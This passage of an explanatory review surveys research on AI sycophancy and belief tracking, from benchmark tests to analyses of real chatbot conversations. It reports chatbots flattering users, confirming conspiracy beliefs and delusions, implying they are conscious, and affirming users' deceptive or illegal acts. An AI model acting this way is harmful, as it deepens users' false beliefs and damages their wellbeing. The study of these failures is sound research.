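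The negative gap suggests why the models made errors. Doubting a claim is a mistake only when the claim is true, so the models did worse when the user was mistaken, whether the user expressed belief or serious doubt. We would expect this if they were often answering "Is the user right?" instead of "Does the user think so?", which Nguyen and Salim call task confusion.

Nguyen and Salim found further evidence in the reasoning that models wrote out before answering. The models mainly checked whether the claim was true in 42.9% of sampled responses. On false claims, they answered correctly in 25.1% of those responses, compared with 75.8% of the others. But some prompts might both encourage fact-checking and be harder to answer, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. The table shows the percentage of false claims on which the models correctly confirmed what the user had said.

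| What the user says | No added instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | **80.7** |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | **62.0** |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | **81.5** |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | **80.6** |

If the models had been unable to track the user's belief, telling them not to check facts should have helped much less. But the correct answer to every question was "yes", so an instruction that only made models more agreeable would also have raised their scores. Nguyen and Salim leave reversed questions, such as "Do I not believe X?", to future work.

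A separate experiment partly addresses this problem. When a language model produces an answer, it gives more attention to some earlier words than to others. Nguyen and Salim reduced the attention that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the claim. The model's accuracy at confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at recognising the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would have lost more accuracy on the second task. The other nine models showed smaller effects, mixed effects or none.

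The five largest models were at least 73% accurate when users said they were 0% to 80% confident, but accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percentage points when users said they were 100% confident. An AI that asks the patient for a probability may therefore answer more accurately, unless the patient is certain.

These studies don't show how the best commercial models behave now, because KaBLE's results cover models that their developers have since replaced, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* tests models on questions about other people's beliefs, and gives credit only when a model answers several versions of a question correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, while GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and humans scored 87.5. Models have improved rapidly on this test, but a model that can follow what another person believes may still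 correct a user who only asked it to confirm that they hold a belief.

The multiple-choice format also leaves out the best reply, "Yes, you believe that jar A works, but the trials suggest it usually doesn't." Nguyen and Salim warn that an instruction against fact-checking could suppress corrections that users need. Developers would have to train a model to confirm that the user holds the belief and then correct it.

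### Keeping a false belief from changing the answer

Models correct users too readily on KaBLE, while other researchers report that models are sycophantic, but these findings come from different tasks. In KaBLE, the claims are clearly true or false, and the model only has to say what the user thinks. In the usual test for factual sycophancy, the model has to say what is true, and the user suggests a wrong answer that may be quite plausible.

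Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four recent commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took difficult multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence in favour of a wrong answer. To make that answer tempting, they used the one that another model picked as most plausible. The added sentence either presented the answer as the user's own belief ("I believe the answer is C") or attributed it to a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

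All of these sources swayed the models, and apparently credible ones did so much more often than the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. The user influenced the models slightly more than an unnamed third party did.

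The models were therefore treating the user's factual belief as evidence, not as a standard, but giving it too much weight.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were agreeing in order to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they said the score depended only on whether the answer was correct. The user's false belief changed the answers by about the same amount either way. The models used the information about who would see the answer in a separate task where it affected how many points they earned, so they had not simply ignored it.

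This is good evidence that the models agree even when the user isn't watching, but it doesn't show how they acquired the tendency. A model could have learned to agree because human raters rewarded it, then kept agreeing regardless of who was reading, just as people who learned good manners to please their parents may keep them when they eat alone.

The most important result for developers is that Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5 but also harder to correct. Shapira and colleagues' comparison included questions that the models had first answered wrongly and where the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When a reliable source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Testing the models only on users' suggestions would therefore make Opus 5 look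 far better without showing that it also resists reliable corrections.

These percentages show how much a model distinguishes between sources. They are not error rates, because half of the suggestions were right. Opus 5 treated the reliable source and the user almost alike, while Sonnet 5 distinguished between them more but very often accepted what the user said.

Better behaviour would follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the AI is 80% sure that jar B is better than jar A, which is odds of 4 to 1. The patient says A is better, and patients like this one are right about such questions 60% of the time. The odds fall to 4 to 1.5, so the AI is still 73% sure of jar B. If instead a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time says A is better, the odds become 4 to 9. The AI is then only 31% sure of jar B and should change its answer.

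Now suppose its developers make it less sycophantic by halving the weight of everything it hears, measured in log-odds. The patient's remark leaves it 77% sure of jar B, which does no harm. But the pharmacist's remark leaves it 57% sure of jar B, so the AI keeps recommending it when it should have switched.

Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by giving models instructions, some of which mentioned only the user, but the models also became less willing to accept suggestions from reliable sources. Across the commercial models, the drops in sycophancy and in acceptance of reliable suggestions had a correlation of 0.87.

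Shapira and colleagues then looked for a cause inside two small open models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and these models have billions each. The team identified 1,000 that supported agreement with users' false claims and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the team repeated the search using only cases with reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights but not all, so it may be possible to reduce one without the other.

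Developers who want to reduce sycophancy should therefore measure both how often a model gives way to an unsupported claim and how often it accepts a well-supported one. Otherwise, they may reward stubbornness, which would be a particular problem for the policy of informing the patient and then deferring, because the patient sometimes knows something that should change the AI's estimate.

These experiments have limits too. The models could reply only with a letter, so they couldn't explain a disagreement or ask the user for reasons. The prompts also stated how reliable a source was, whereas a patient who mentions "a pharmacist I know" gives an AI much less information about the source's reliability.

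### Acting on the difference

An AI could register the patient's belief, keep its own estimate accurate and still hand over jar A without saying anything. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems use what they can infer about a user's mistake. In one example, a programmer sees an error about a missing module, concludes that a software package is missing and asks the AI to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in an environment that doesn't use it. Reinstalling the package would follow the instruction but leave the error in place.

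The test contains 390 such cases from programming, education, culture and personal preferences. Ruan and colleagues first asked six models for a solution with no mention of the user's beliefs. They then asked the models to infer the user's belief and background and use them in the solution. GPT-5.6-Sol's average solution score rose from 24.4 to 37.5 out of 100.

Telling the model to reason step by step brought its score only to 26.0, so the gain came from thinking about the user and not just from thinking for longer. In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues gave models descriptions of users' beliefs taken from the wrong cases, and average scores fell. But Claude Sonnet 5's score on the preference cases fell from 31.9 to 27.5 when it inferred the user's belief first.

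More information about the user helped even more. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 37.5 to 68.4 when it could also see ten earlier turns of the interaction. An AI that sees only one sentence about jar A has to guess at the patient's reasons, but a longer conversation might show that the patient mixed up two labels or once recovered after taking the jar's contents.

Training can also improve this ability. Ruan and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for correctly inferring users' beliefs and backgrounds and for solving their problems. With ten turns of history, its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in each of the four areas.

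The scores warrant some caution because language models wrote the users' beliefs and the conversations, and one of the six tested models, Qwen3.8-27B, also graded the answers. Human experts agreed with its grades for solutions 83% of the time. A bigger problem is that the user is mistaken in every case, so an AI that suspected every user of being wrong might do well on this test but be very frustrating to use. Developers would also need cases in which the user is right, to measure how often the AI wrongly concludes that the user is mistaken.

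Ruan and colleagues had software experts examine 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. The experts judged that 23 of the initial instructions contained something incorrect and another 24 only left something out. In all 47 cases, following the instruction literally would not have fully completed the task.

| What the agent did | Number of cases | Share of the 47 |
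|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction literally | 22 | 46.8% |
| Asked for clarification but kept the user's mistaken picture | 16 | 34.0% |
| Recognised the problem and adapted | 9 | **19.1%** |

With so few cases, the true share of agents that adapt could plausibly be from 10% to 33%. Ruan and colleagues also sampled only conversations with more than eight turns. Some of these were probably long because the first instruction was faulty, so 47% may be too high for coding requests in general.

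The results also don't show whether the nine successful agents respected the users' choices. An agent counted as successful if it recognised the problem and acted to address it. It might have explained the mistake and asked what to do, or done something else without telling the user. The difference may be small for a programmer who wants working code, but it matters more for the patient, whose jars the AI might swap instead of explaining the figures.

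### What happens in real conversations

The tests so far measure how models respond to mistakes that researchers invented or selected. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often AI systems reinforce false beliefs in ordinary use. AI models rated the conversations to protect users' privacy.

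Raters in a study by Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes confirming delusions and supplying made-up information. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. When the study also counted moderate cases, and cases in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions, the rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, 5% for health and less than 1% for software.

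False beliefs most often grew when a user suggested something, Claude confirmed it enthusiastically, and the user built on the confirmation. Claude rarely invented a falsehood outright. Some users came to believe that relatives, colleagues and government agencies were all conspiring against them, while Claude replied "CONFIRMED". These conversations usually became more extreme as they went on. A test with a single question and answer would miss this escalation, because each reply may go only slightly further than the one before.

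Sharma and colleagues call the distortion "potential" because they could see the conversations but not what the users believed or did afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and most of these users still held it and expressed no regret. The true rate is probably higher, since people who change their minds later rarely return to the chat to say so.

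*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines some of the worst cases, using 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their families'. Where the chatbot could be identified, it was mostly GPT-4o. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, for example by saying that an idea could become intellectual property worth billions.

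Some of the false beliefs came from the chatbots. About a fifth of the chatbots' messages implied that the chatbot was conscious or had feelings, and all 19 users came to treat it as sentient. An AI that corrects a false belief only after a user states it would miss the ones it has just introduced.

Moore and colleagues selected people who had suffered harm, so their figures can't show how common such conversations are or whether the chatbot caused the delusions. Their definition of sycophancy is broad enough to include summarising what the user said to show understanding, which chatbots did in 36.3% of messages. That is close to what KaBLE rewards. Whether a sentence like "You believe your neighbours are watching you" shows careful listening or begins to agree with the user depends on the rest of the reply.

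### Whether people want to be corrected

Users may reward an AI for confirming their mistakes. In the feedback data that Sharma and colleagues examined, users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Although Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion. Training on such preferences can therefore make an AI more likely to confirm users' mistakes, just as raters' false beliefs about what an AI has done can distort what it learns.

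*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) examined online posts and comments in which users complained that ChatGPT had reinforced false beliefs. Some described financial or personal harm, and one worried that flattery could give whole populations unrealistic ideas about their own abilities. These complaints can't show what most users think, but they do show that thumbs-up ratings aren't the only user feedback that matters.

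The two findings are compatible because someone who thinks the chatbot is right has good reason to approve of its answer, and may regret it only after learning the truth. A thumbs-up reflects what the person preferred at the time, while a later complaint is closer to an informed preference. An AI that aims to satisfy informed preferences can't learn them from reactions people give before they have the relevant information.

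These studies also don't compare agreeing with users to correcting them well. People may prefer agreement to a blunt "that's wrong" but not to an explanation that takes their reasons seriously. AI has succeeded in reducing belief in conspiracy theories, which suggests that many people will listen to patient argument, at least after they have agreed to take part in a study.

### Moral beliefs

It is much harder to test how AI systems handle moral beliefs, because researchers have no agreed list of the true ones. They can still test whether a system recognizes that a user holds a moral belief. If the eighty-five-year-old patient writes "I believe that people over eighty should leave expensive medicine to the young" and asks "Do I believe that?", the correct answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. Researchers could run a version of KaBLE that compares popular moral views with unpopular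 ones. If models were more likely to confirm that a user holds a view when the view is popular, they would probably be confusing whether the user holds it with whether it is acceptable.

It is harder to judge whether an AI should resist a moral belief than a factual one. Shapira and colleagues could judge that a model gave way too easily because each question had a known answer and each source could have a known record of accuracy. Nobody can say that a philosopher has been right about 90% of previous moral questions. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive agreement about personal or moral judgements, so reducing the first may not reduce the second.

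*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI responses with people's. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deception or illegal behaviour. If humans approved of an action in 40 cases out of 100, the models would approve in about 60. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair their relationships.

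This is strong evidence that the models differ from people and that the difference affects what people are willing to do, but it doesn't prove that the human judgements were right. Most readers will agree with the humans when a user has deceived someone. People may disagree about the patient who refuses medicine because of their age, however, and an AI that matched the average answer would only be reporting what is popular.

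Sharma and colleagues avoided this difficulty by not judging whether the AI's moral opinions were correct. They looked for conversations in which users left moral judgements to the AI, often by asking questions such as "am I wrong?" Claude sometimes replied with confident verdicts, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. The team counted this as a risk because the AI's values could replace the user's.

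That method rests on Sharma and colleagues' view that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement does harm even if it means well. A moral realist could reply that someone in an abusive relationship may need to hear that the treatment is wrong, and that the main question is whether the AI is right. The data can't settle that dispute. The study detected no cases in which a user had actually adopted a moral judgement at odds with their own values, but it could detect one only if the user recognised it during the same conversation.

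One test of moral sycophancy would not require knowing the right answer. Suppose the patient and the daughter disagree about who should have the last jar, and each separately describes the same facts to the same AI. If it tells the patient that he or she should have the jar, but tells the daughter that the sicker patient should, it is agreeing with whoever asks. A realist would say that at least one of the answers is wrong. A relativist might accept both, provided the AI had told each person that it was answering by that person's own standards.
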